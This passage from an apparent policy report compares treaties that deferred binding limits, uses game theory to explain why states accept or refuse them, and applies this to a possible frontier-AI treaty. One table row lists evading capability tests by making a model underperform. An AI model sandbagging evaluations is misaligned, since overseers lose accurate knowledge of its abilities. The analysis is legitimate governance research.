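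Both accounts can be right, because they judge the framework by different standards. The convention gave governments a permanent forum, and without one they would probably have found it harder to agree on Paris after Copenhagen. Its record on binding limits is much poorer. The conference of the parties agreed on numerical limits less than six years after the convention was adopted, but it could not extend them to the largest emitters. It eventually kept those emitters in the negotiations by no longer asking them to accept binding limits.

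## Other treaties that left their hard rules for later

Debate about framework treaties focuses mostly on the ozone and climate conventions, but two cases cannot show how often deferral works. A wider comparison must select cases regardless of how they ended. This section includes cases in which the first treaty is binding and its negotiators left the main specific obligation to a later instrument.

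The conventions on air pollution, ozone, climate and conventional weapons fit this pattern well, as does the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Four others fit loosely. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons and lacks only a way to check compliance. The conventions on hazardous waste, biodiversity and tobacco contained many duties from the start, but each deferred one important part.

Only the first three rows below concern binding numbers. In the other rows, the rule left for later is something else, such as a ban or an inspection system, and the four questions apply to that rule. For these rows, "largest producers" means the states that do most of the regulated activity. The first count of months runs from the first treaty to the adoption of the later rule, and the second runs from adoption to entry into force. A case with a figure in both columns therefore passes the first two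 questions.

| First treaty | Rule left for later | Number? | Months to adoption | Further months to entry into force | Largest producers bound? | Tightened later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, 1979 | Sulphur cuts, 1985 | Yes | 68 | 26 | In part | Yes |
| Ozone, 1985 | CFC and halon limits, 1987 | Yes | 30 | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Climate, 1992 | Emission limits, 1997 | Yes | 67 | 86 | No | Yes, then lapsed |
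| Conventional weapons, 1980 | Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | No | 180 | 34 | Yes | No |
| Conventional weapons, 1980 | Rules on autonomous weapons | No | None yet | – | – | – |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Pathogen-sharing annex | In part | None yet | – | – | – |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Verification protocol | No | None, talks collapsed in 2001 | – | – | – |
| Hazardous waste, 1989 | Liability for damage, 1999 | No | 129 | Not in force | No | No |
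| Biodiversity, 1992 | Trade in modified organisms, 2000 | No | 92 | 43 | In part | Liability rules added in 2010 |
| Tobacco, 2003 | Illicit trade, 2012 | No | 114 | 70 | In part | No |

### Sulphur in Europe

The 1979 air pollution convention required little of its members. Under Article 2, they "shall endeavour to limit" air pollution and reduce it "as far as possible", according to the *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015) from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, which provides the secretariat. The first protocol, in 1984, only arranged funding for EMEP, the monitoring programme. The first numerical limit came in July 1985, when states agreed in Helsinki to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993.

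West Germany did much to end the deadlock. It opposed binding cuts in 1979 but began to demand them in 1982, after scientists reported widespread damage to German forests. The convention's monitoring and research, which Bodansky and Diringer emphasise, probably mattered less to West Germany than the damage it had found at home.

The Helsinki protocol let a country cut either its total emissions or the amount that crossed its borders. This suited the Soviet Union, which could clean up plants near its western border and leave those further east alone. Britain, Poland and the United States, all large emitters, did not join.

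Britain did join the next sulphur protocol, adopted in Oslo in 1994, which gave each country its own emissions ceiling. It needed sixteen ratifications to take effect. Slovenia supplied the sixteenth on 7 May 1998, and the protocol entered into force ninety days later. The status list in the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* shows that Russia, Poland and Ukraine signed but never ratified. Their absence could not hold up the others, because the sixteen ratifications could come from countries of any size, whatever their emissions.

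Individual ceilings made the Oslo protocol harder to join. Before Monaco, Cyprus and Lithuania could become parties, the existing members had to agree by consensus on a ceiling for each. The uniform 30% cut required no such agreement because every party had the same target.

UNECE reports that sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 70% and credits the convention's protocols with much of the region's progress. Statistical evidence for the protocols' effect is weaker. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova's *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) found that countries that ratified the Helsinki protocol cut their emissions sharply, but it detected no effect from the protocol after accounting for countries already inclined to cut being more likely to join. Arild Aakvik and Sigve Tjøtta's *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (2011) detected no effect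 from either sulphur protocol. As with the early CFC cuts, some governments may have acted because they expected a treaty, and these methods can miss that effect.

### Biological weapons and the failed inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The Soviet Union, which had a veto, ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after ratifying, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

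The parties tried to close the gap in stages. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information each year on laboratories and disease outbreaks, but for many years most sent none. In 1991 they asked experts to study possible ways to verify compliance, and in 1994 a special conference opened talks on a legally binding instrument. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete compromise text. Under it, states would declare their most relevant facilities, accept routine visits to them, and admit investigators when another state suspected a violation.

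In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and any further attempt to fix it. It argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The negotiating group worked by consensus, so the talks ended. That December the United States also proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties had to suspend their review conference for a year. The convention still has no verification protocol.

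The American objection had some technical basis. Equipment that grows microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small laboratory is easy to hide. Supporters of the protocol replied that even a moderate risk of exposure would make cheating more dangerous, so inspections did not have to be certain to catch a violator. The other states could have adopted the text among themselves, but it would not have covered the world's largest biotechnology industry.

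This case counts strongly against the idea that a framework gradually builds towards hard rules. One government ended the process even though the parties had a treaty in force, a reporting system, an expert study and more than six years of formal talks.

The same convention also contains a deferral that worked. Article IX obliged the parties to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and about twenty years later states adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which included inspectors and deadlines for destroying stocks. Inspections were easier for chemical weapons than for biological ones because a militarily useful chemical arsenal runs to many tonnes and because the chemical industry helped to design the inspections.

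### From blinding lasers to autonomous weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is close to a pure framework. The main text contains general and procedural rules, and a separate protocol covers each type of weapon. States adopted three protocols with the convention and added others later.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the question of lasers that blind soldiers in 1986. The United States opposed a ban until September 1995, when the Pentagon adopted its own policy against such weapons. States adopted the protocol banning them the following month, and it took effect in July 1998. The United States, Russia and China have all joined. The major powers gave up little, because the ban came before any army had used the lasers widely and covers only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not cover the lasers that armies use to measure distance or disable sensors.

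Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike, are a much harder subject. States have discussed them under the convention since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The experts agreed on a set of elements in September 2026, and a review conference met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with them. The comparison below comes from *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞.

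| Source of the proposal | Result sought | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Conference paper | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | Document of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

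The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document more easily as technology changed and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also said no one had shown a need for new legal restrictions. The seven states answered that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements in treaty talks instead of discussing them all again.

The conference president said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "develop" an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Russia, the United States and Israel did most to block a binding mandate, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). The parties could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference.

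Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The new decision goes further than the 2023 one because the experts must now draft a document. It is still not a negotiating mandate like those for Kyoto or the mercury treaty, since it does not commit anyone to a protocol. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether the document should be binding, but they too must decide by consensus, so the governments that refused in November can refuse again.

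The experts' earlier agreement is also more limited than it sounds. According to 日本時事新聞, the International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that the group had restated general principles of existing law without agreeing on what to prohibit. The committee wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and on those that target people.

Most governments would have supported more, and on 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The governments in favour could negotiate a treaty in another forum, as willing states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and several European states near Russia have recently left the landmine ban.

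### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 without its most disputed part. They set aside the details of its central mechanism to finish the agreement, according to a Euronews report cited in Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale*. Under this mechanism, countries would share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs.

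Under the agreement, participating manufacturers are to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production during a pandemic, according to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026). But the figure does not yet apply to anyone, because the annex still has to define "participating manufacturer."

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex. Another two-week round ended on 13 November without a final text, and governments now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ramakrishnan reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) that September's talks had not settled how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential or which laboratories and databases to use. Some delegations saw no reason to hurry, given the stakes.

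The largest dispute is over what companies must promise before they receive the material. The African Group has proposed that a manufacturer sign two contracts, one with a country or regional hub for access and one with WHO for benefit sharing, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*. The United States, home to some of the largest drug companies, left WHO in January 2026, so even a finished annex may not bind it.

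States cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they adopt the annex. Unlike the ozone and climate conventions, the agreement therefore does not let a government accept the general treaty and refuse the rest. This protects the bargaining position of developing countries, which fear that they would share pathogens and receive little in return. But it also means that, eighteen months after adoption, even the agreement's uncontroversial provisions do not bind anyone. The delay is too short to count as a failure, but it shows that linking two instruments does not by itself produce agreement on the harder one.

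### Waste, tobacco and modified organisms

The parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste took more than ten years to adopt the liability protocol they had promised in 1989. The protocol sets out who must pay when waste causes damage during shipment or disposal. It needs only twenty ratifications to enter into force, but it still lacks them almost 27 years after its adoption, and no large industrialised exporter has ratified it. Adoption was easier than ratification because it did not bind the exporters.

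The tobacco protocol has been more successful. It took effect in 2018 and requires governments to license manufacturers and track cigarette packs to reduce smuggling. China, the largest producer of cigarettes, signed the protocol but has not ratified it. The United States cannot join because it never ratified the parent convention.

The biodiversity convention's protocol on genetically modified organisms is the best precedent in the table for regulating a technology before it has caused proven harm. It lets countries refuse imports of seeds and other living modified organisms on precautionary grounds. Kummer Peiry (2021), in *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations*, notes that states negotiated it without scientific evidence of damage, after African countries led by Ethiopia had called for talks. A binding treaty is therefore possible without a disaster first. But the United States,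 Canada and Argentina, among the largest growers of modified crops, did not join.

### What larger studies of treaties find

*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues, reviews 224 studies of treaties on subjects from human rights to trade. They found consistent evidence of the intended effects only for treaties on trade and finance. An enforcement mechanism was the only choice open to negotiators that seemed able to make other kinds of treaty more effective.

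That finding fits the ozone regime, whose members restricted trade with non-members, and suggests that a binding AI limit without any penalty might change little. It is weaker evidence against treaties in general, because when almost every state joins, researchers have few non-members to compare with the members. Non-members may also change their behaviour because of the treaty, which makes its measured effect smaller than the real one.

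Studies based on detailed case histories reach more favourable conclusions. Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues examined fourteen regimes in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002) and concluded that most had improved on what would have happened without them but had not solved the problem. This method can use evidence that a statistical model leaves out, but it depends on experts' judgement of what would have happened otherwise.

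High compliance does not settle the disagreement. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply because their treaties require little more than they would do anyway. Russia's Kyoto target is a clear example.

All of this research concerns what treaties achieve. It does not estimate how often a framework convention leads to a binding limit, which AI negotiators would want to know.

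### How far the table can be trusted

Seven of the ten deferred rules in the table were adopted, and six entered into force. Only the ozone limits and the laser ban clearly bound the largest producers, and only the ozone limits pass on all four questions.

These counts are too small to support a forecast. Even if the ten rows were a random sample, seven adoptions out of ten would be compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%, at 95% confidence. All three numerical rows reached adoption and entry into force, but three out of three would still be compatible with a true rate of about 30%.

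The rows are not a random sample either, because conventions that led to a protocol attract more study than those that stalled early. The success rate also depends on how cases are classified. Members of the biodiversity convention set their best-known numerical goal, to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030, in a 2022 decision that is not legally binding. The table does not count this as a failed deferred limit because the 1992 convention never promised a number. Counting it would give three successes out of four, and counting other environmental conventions without binding numbers would lower the rate further.

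The cases also influenced one another. Climate negotiators knew about the ozone precedent, and the two rows on conventional weapons share a treaty and a consensus rule. Two of the three cases without an adopted rule are still under negotiation and could yet produce one.

How long deferral takes is somewhat clearer. The median wait for adoption was 92 months, or nearly eight years, among the seven adopted rules. For the six that took effect, the median time from the first treaty to entry into force was about twelve years. By comparison, ChatGPT had been public for four years in November 2026. Both medians leave out rules that were never adopted, so a government that signs a framework convention should expect to wait longer than these figures.

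## What makes states accept or refuse a limit

Treaties with similar clauses have led to very different results, so legal form alone cannot explain why states accept some limits and refuse others. Six explanations are common, and each makes a different prediction:

- **National cost and benefit.** Governments accept a limit when they expect their own country to gain from it, so the calculations of the largest producers should decide the outcome.
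- **Available substitutes.** Limits follow when companies can replace the product at modest cost, or expect to be able to soon.
- **Few producers.** Limits are easier to agree when a handful of states do most of the activity.
- **Agreed science.** Limits follow once experts from rival countries accept the same account of the harm.
- **Penalties for outsiders.** States join when staying out costs them more than joining.
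- **Payments to reluctant states.** States that would lose from a limit join once others cover the loss.

The explanations overlap. A cheap substitute lowers the national cost, for instance, and a payment offsets it.

### American costs and benefits under Montreal and Kyoto

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019) makes the best-known case for the first explanation in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. He argues that the United States pressed for the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol largely because of what each would do for Americans. His figures are below, in billions of dollars.

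| Case | US benefits | US costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal's limits, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's limits, United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures come from the EPA and are in 1985 dollars. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures, in 1990 dollars, from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Converting both to the same year's dollars would hardly change the contrast.

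On these numbers, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, and it would have gained another $2.2 trillion if the others joined. In the projections behind the table, ozone loss in 2100 is 50% with no controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the protocol. American action alone would mostly have delayed the loss, so the United States had a strong reason to bring in reluctant countries and help pay for their cuts.

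The contrast holds for the world as a whole, though it is less extreme. Sunstein estimates a net gain of roughly $900 billion from Montreal by 2060. For Kyoto he estimates a net loss of about $120 billion to $240 billion, depending on whether income from selling emission allowances counts as a benefit.

These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Most of the American benefit from Montreal comes from avoiding deaths from skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million such deaths by 2165 without controls and about 200,000 with a 50% cut in CFCs. The estimated benefit therefore depends on a forecast of almost 180 years, the money value placed on a life, and a low discount rate (the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits). Kyoto's cost to the United States depends on how freely countries can trade allowances. Nordhaus and Boyer put it at $91 billion with worldwide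 trading, $325 billion with trading among industrialised countries and $852 billion with none. Kyoto's estimated benefit is small because they expected the protocol to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, since it didn't limit developing countries' emissions.

Magraw (2011), in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, rejects both parts of the argument. He considers the Kyoto figures too speculative to be meaningful, partly because governments saw the protocol as the first of several and nobody could estimate the value of the later ones. Magraw, who worked for the US government from 1992 to 2001, recalls no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis that did much to shape its climate policy. He points instead to a Congress hostile to regulation, the influence of the oil and coal industries, and a Senate that was refusing environmental treaties in general.

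The dates support Magraw on one point. Senators cannot have relied on Nordhaus and Boyer's book, because it was published in 2000, three years after the Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution. But Sunstein claims only that officials had a rough sense that costs were high and benefits low, and the resolution did object to economic harm. His evidence is better for Montreal. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, and Benedick described the study as a "major break" in the dispute within the Reagan administration.

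Orszag and Dinan (2011), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, accept that governments respond to perceived costs and benefits, but object that the climate estimates turn a small chance of catastrophe into a modest, certain loss. A government that wanted insurance against the worst outcomes would see a much larger benefit from limiting emissions. The objection matters for AI because much of the disputed harm is catastrophic and has no precedent, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

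Their comment also includes estimates that allow a simple test of Sunstein's view. A warming of 2.5°C would cost India 4.93% of its national income, the richer European countries 2.83%, the United States 0.45% and China 0.22%, while Russia would gain 0.65%. Europe's support for climate limits and the reluctance of the United States and China fit this pattern. India does not, because it had the most to lose and still refused a limit. Orszag and Dinan point to its low income, and a government that wants a limit may still be unable to afford its share of the cost.

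### Barrett's treaty game

A state can also refuse a treaty that would benefit it, because it expects to gain from other countries' restraint without limiting itself. Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) works out how large a treaty can become when every state can do this.

In a simple version of his game, all states are identical and each chooses whether to restrain itself. Restraint costs a state *c* and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of *b*. Suppose there are ten states, with *c* = 5 and *b* = 2. A state that restrains itself alone gets 2 − 5 = −3, so none does. If all ten restrain themselves, each gets 20 − 5 = 15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all players end up worse off when each does what is best for itself than when they all cooperate.

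A treaty lets its members decide together. If two members restrained themselves, each would get 4 − 5 = −1, so they would not do it. With three members, each would get 6 − 5 = 1, so they would restrain themselves. In general, a treaty is worthwhile only if it has more than *c*/*b* members. Here *c*/*b* is 2.5, so the treaty needs at least three.

None of the three states has a reason to leave. If one left, the other two would no longer find restraint worthwhile and would abandon it, and the payoff to the state that left would fall from 1 to 0.

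A fourth state would lose by joining. Outside the treaty, it bears no cost and gets 6 from the three members' restraint. As a member, it would get 8 − 5 = 3. The loss is *c* − *b* = 3 because its own restraint would cost it 5 and bring it only 2, with the rest of the benefit going to other states. Every other outsider faces the same choice, so the treaty stays at three members and produces a total gain of 45 for the ten states, compared with 150 if all of them took part.

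In Barrett's analysis, repeating the game doesn't help, although it lets the members punish a cheat. They punish it by ceasing to restrain themselves for a period while the cheat makes amends by restraining itself alone. Each punisher gets 2 during that period. In a treaty of three, forgiving the cheat at once would give each member only 1, so the threat to punish is credible. In a treaty of four, forgiving would give each member 3, so the threat isn't credible, because a potential cheat knows the members would rather forgive.

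In this game, a large treaty is stable only when it achieves little. With *c* = 149 and *b* = 1, a treaty of 150 states is stable, but each member gains only 1. With the original numbers, 150 states could gain 295 each, but only three would join. Barrett concludes that states cooperate least when they would gain most from cooperating.

He also found that assuming perfect compliance does not change the size of a treaty in this version of the game. That fits the Kyoto Protocol, which had full compliance but small coverage.

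The game's result of three members shouldn't be read as a forecast, since real states differ in size and many treaties have far more members. The result also assumes that when one state leaves a larger treaty, the rest stay. If each member expected its exit to trigger others until the treaty shrank to the next stable size, treaties of six and nine would also hold. In a treaty of six, a member gets 7, whereas leaving would shrink the treaty to three and give it 6. A more reliable conclusion from the game is that a state still has an incentive to stay out when others join.

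### Penalties and the tipping point

A penalty on outsiders can remove the incentive to stay out. A state gains *c* − *b* = 3 by staying out, however many others join. If the members can impose a penalty of at least 3, joining is at least as good as staying out, and full membership is stable.

A trade penalty usually grows with membership, because an outsider loses access to more markets. Suppose that each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.5.

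| Other states in the treaty | Payoff outside | Payoff inside | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 | 3 | Stay out |
| 5 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | 7 | Stay out |
| 6 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 9 | Equal |
| 7 | 14 − 3.5 = 10.5 | 11 | Join |
| 9 | 18 − 4.5 = 13.5 | 15 | Join |

Under the same rules, the treaty can now be stable with either three members or all ten states. With three members, the penalty is too weak to attract a fourth. Once seven states have joined, none gains by leaving and each outsider gains by joining, so the treaty grows to ten. An entry trigger can help the treaty reach that tipping point, since no state has to meet its obligations until enough others have ratified.

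The table leaves out the harm penalties do to members, who also lose trade and may face tariffs in return. A small group that penalises a large economy could suffer more than its target, and its threat would not be believed. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models an embargo on countries that stay out of a climate agreement. In some cases, the threat holds together a global agreement that would otherwise fail. In others, it is unnecessary, has no effect or makes matters worse.

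### Montreal's trade restrictions and fund

Barrett thinks every industrialised country would have wanted to ban ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country banned them. In his view, the Montreal Protocol still had to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and stop production from moving to states outside the treaty. The parties used payments for the first and trade restrictions for the second.

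Article 4 of the protocol introduced the restrictions in stages. From 1990, members could not import CFCs or halons from non-members. From 1993, they also could not export these chemicals to non-members, and they began to refuse non-members' products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The parties considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, but decided in 1993 that this was impractical. A non-member could trade on the same terms as a member if it could show that it met the limits and reported its data.

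For a developing country without CFC factories, the choice was easy. It would lose its supplies within a few years if it stayed out, whereas joining would let it keep buying CFCs during the ten-year grace period and impose only a small burden later.

China and India could make their own CFCs and had large home markets, so the restrictions threatened them less. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, chiefly for countries in this position. They offered $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Sunstein gives a higher initial figure of $400 million. Even that is tiny next to the $2.2 trillion that the EPA's numbers imply the United States would gain from other countries' participation.

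The fund pays the extra cost of giving up a chemical. A refrigerator factory, for example, can claim the cost of converting its production line to a new coolant, less any savings, but not the cost of a new factory. Seven industrialised and seven developing countries sit on the committee that approves projects, and agencies such as the World Bank carry them out. Under later agreements, the fund also paid to close CFC plants. China received $150 million over about ten years for this, in yearly instalments that depended on inspectors confirming that production had fallen.

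The London Amendment also protected developing countries if the money did not arrive. A government could notify the parties that it was unable to meet its limits for lack of support, and the parties could not treat it as a violator until they had considered the matter.

### Why the climate treaties had no equivalent

Barrett notes that Kyoto had no means of deterring free riders. Trade restrictions would have been much harder to design for greenhouse gases than for CFCs. Customs officers can look for a few chemicals and the machines that contain them, but making almost any product uses energy, so a comparable climate rule would have to cover most of world trade or estimate the emissions behind each import. The United States, the largest country outside Kyoto, was also the world's largest economy, and a European ban on its goods would have hurt Europe badly. The EU's new carbon charge on imports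 such as steel and cement comes closest to a penalty, but it is the EU's own law, not part of a treaty, and it depends on how a product was made rather than on whether its country of origin has joined one.

After 2001, donors led by the EU pledged $410 million a year to help developing countries with climate change, according to Sunstein. That was more than the ozone fund received in its early years, but trivial compared with the cost of changing how a country produces its energy. The most generous payments under Kyoto were expected to go to countries that had to do little in return. In Nordhaus and Boyer's model, Russia and eastern Europe earned about $112 billion from selling surplus allowances, but that prospect shrank when the United States, the main expected buyer, withdrew.

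Sunstein suggested bringing China in by giving it enough emissions allowances to sell some at a profit. Orszag and Dinan answered that this would transfer income from the United States to China, making the deal better for China but worse for the United States. The ozone fund avoided this problem because its donors gained far more than they paid.

### Did the trade threat matter?

Members hardly ever had to use the restrictions against a large trading partner, and almost every state eventually joined. An effective threat would explain both facts, but so would states having other reasons to join.

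Taiwan could not join the Montreal Protocol because most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it had no vote and no access to the protocol's fund. It still ended CFC consumption by 1996, on the timetable for industrialised countries, most likely to protect its exports. South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, shortly before members began refusing products containing CFCs from non-members.

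The main evidence against the threat of restrictions as an explanation is that China and India held out until the parties agreed to create the fund, although the restrictions had been in the protocol from the start. The restrictions also cannot explain why the United States and the European Community ratified in 1988. The United States expected to gain from the limits anyway, and no group of outsiders was large enough to threaten it or the Community.

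The trade threat probably had little effect on whether the first limit was adopted, but did much to spread it to other countries, mainly smaller ones that depended on trade. It may also have reassured the first members. DuPont warned that CFC production could move to countries outside an agreement, which would have made deep cuts harder for governments to defend at home.

### Two dominant AI powers

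Barrett's game seems encouraging for AI because two states hold most of the computing power. Two states with *c* = 5 and *b* = 2 would still refuse a treaty, since each would get 4 − 5 = −1. But if *b* rises to 3, each gets 6 − 5 = 1, and the treaty is stable because either state's exit would end it. Two states can agree without a trade penalty whenever 2*b* is greater than *c*. If a government came to believe that unrestrained development at home endangered its own citizens enough for *b* to exceed *c*, it would restrain its companies without a treaty, as the United States could have done with CFCs.

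The game assumes, however, that a state cares only about its own costs and benefits. Suppose instead that being ahead has a value, and that whatever the leader gains from its lead the follower loses. Without a treaty, the leader expects to keep a lead worth 3. The follower expects to catch up, and so expects 0. The two could consider three kinds of limit:

- An equal ceiling that removes the lead gives each state 1. The follower accepts and the leader refuses.
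- A freeze that preserves the whole lead gives the leader 4 and the follower −2. The leader accepts and the follower refuses.
- A ceiling that preserves part of the lead fails as well. The leader needs to keep a lead worth at least 2, and the follower cannot accept one worth more than 1.

Both states would value the restraint itself, but they disagree about who would win without it. New evidence about the danger would help only if it raised *b* enough to outweigh that disagreement. A clear change in the race could also help, for example if the leader came to doubt that it would stay ahead.

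Secret cheating makes agreement harder still. Barrett assumes that every state can see what the others do. If states can't, one that keeps its word may be the only one restraining itself, which gives it 3 − 5 = −2. If cheating brings no lead, a treaty is then worth joining only if the chance that the other side is cheating is at most one in three. If the cheat also gains a lead worth 3, the honest state gets −5, and the acceptable chance of cheating falls to one in six.

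States are also more tempted to cheat when a lead over the other side is valuable. Suppose a state that complies for ten years gains 10 in total, while a state that cheats gains 3 a year until the other side finds out and the treaty ends. The cheating state then comes out ahead if it stays undetected for four years. If the lead is worth another 3 a year, it gains 6 a year and needs only two years. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why states that compete over a technology need faster and more reliable inspection than states that only want to share a cost.

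The Montreal Protocol's other tools, trade penalties and payments, offer limited help here. Two AI powers that agreed on a limit could use them together to get smaller states to join, but neither power could use them on the other at low cost. Each would lose the trade it cut off, and might see a payment to its rival as funding the rival's next advance.

### Ranking the explanations

The ozone regime had all six factors in its favour, so it cannot show which mattered most. Comparing it with the other treaties helps to separate their effects. The list below ranks the factors by how well each one distinguishes limits that states adopted and the largest producers accepted from limits that stalled or lost coverage.

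| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cost and benefit | Ozone, Kyoto, blinding lasers, biological weapons inspections | India's refusal of a climate limit |
| 2. Available substitutes | Ozone, climate, blinding lasers | Tells us little about inspections or liability |
| 3. Penalties for outsiders | Ozone's full membership, Kyoto's missing members | The sulphur and laser rules took effect without them |
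| 4. Payments to reluctant states | China and India on ozone, Russia on Kyoto | Kyoto lost coverage despite them |
| 5. Agreed science | The timing of Montreal, the 1994 sulphur protocol | Climate, modified organisms |
| 6. Few producers | Ozone | Biological weapons inspections, autonomous weapons |

The first explanation is that states accept limits they expect to benefit from, but this can become circular if a refusal is itself taken as proof that the state expected to lose. A stricter test is whether a leading producer had already adopted a similar rule at home, or was about to. Before accepting treaty limits on CFCs and blinding lasers, the United States had restricted CFC sprays, was due to decide on further CFC rules, and had given up the lasers. It had no comparable limit on greenhouse gases before Kyoto, which it did not ratify, and it did not want inspectors in its own biological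 laboratories.

Substitutes come second because they affect the outcome mainly through cost. They do not have to exist when states sign. DuPont, for example, supported a limit on CFCs years before its replacements were ready. Armies that gave up blinding lasers could keep their other lasers, which were a different kind of substitute.

The ranking of penalties against payments is less certain, because only the ozone regime used both on a serious scale. Penalties rank slightly higher because Taiwan complied without being paid, while Kyoto's surplus allowances helped bring Russia in but did not keep it in for a second round. For the largest producers, neither seems to have mattered as much as their own costs and benefits.

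Scientific agreement seems to affect when states act more than whether they act. The research that Bodansky and Diringer emphasise helped the air pollution talks. But binding climate limits came to cover less even as the science became more certain, and the protocol on modified organisms needed no proof of damage. Magraw adds that uncertainty gives reluctant governments an excuse for delay. If he is right, settling the science removes that excuse, but those governments may still be reluctant.

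The number of producers is the least important factor. Members of a small group can bargain with and monitor one another more easily, which helps once they want a limit. But each member's refusal also does more damage. One refusal ended the talks on biological weapons inspections, and either of the two leading AI states could block a limit on frontier AI in the same way.

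## What an AI limit would count

Negotiators have to choose a unit before governments can accept or refuse a limit on frontier AI. The ozone treaties use tonnes weighted by ozone damage, and the climate treaties use tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by how much it warms the planet. Scientists revise these weights occasionally and modestly. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first period and 25 in the second.

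AI has no unit this stable, because developers keep finding ways to get a more capable model from the same amount of compute. Negotiators could limit the compute used to train a model, the chips someone holds, or what a finished model can do in tests.

| Unit | Who would measure it | How to evade it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, in FLOP | Developers calculate it and inspectors check their records | Train in secret, or improve the model in ways the limit does not count | Better algorithms need less compute |
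| Chips held, in H100-equivalents | Owners register them and inspectors count them | Smuggle chips, or link many small clusters | The same chips train stronger models |
| Tested capabilities | Companies or government testers | Make the model underperform, or improve it after the test | New dangers appear that no test covers |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second.

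### Thresholds in existing proposals

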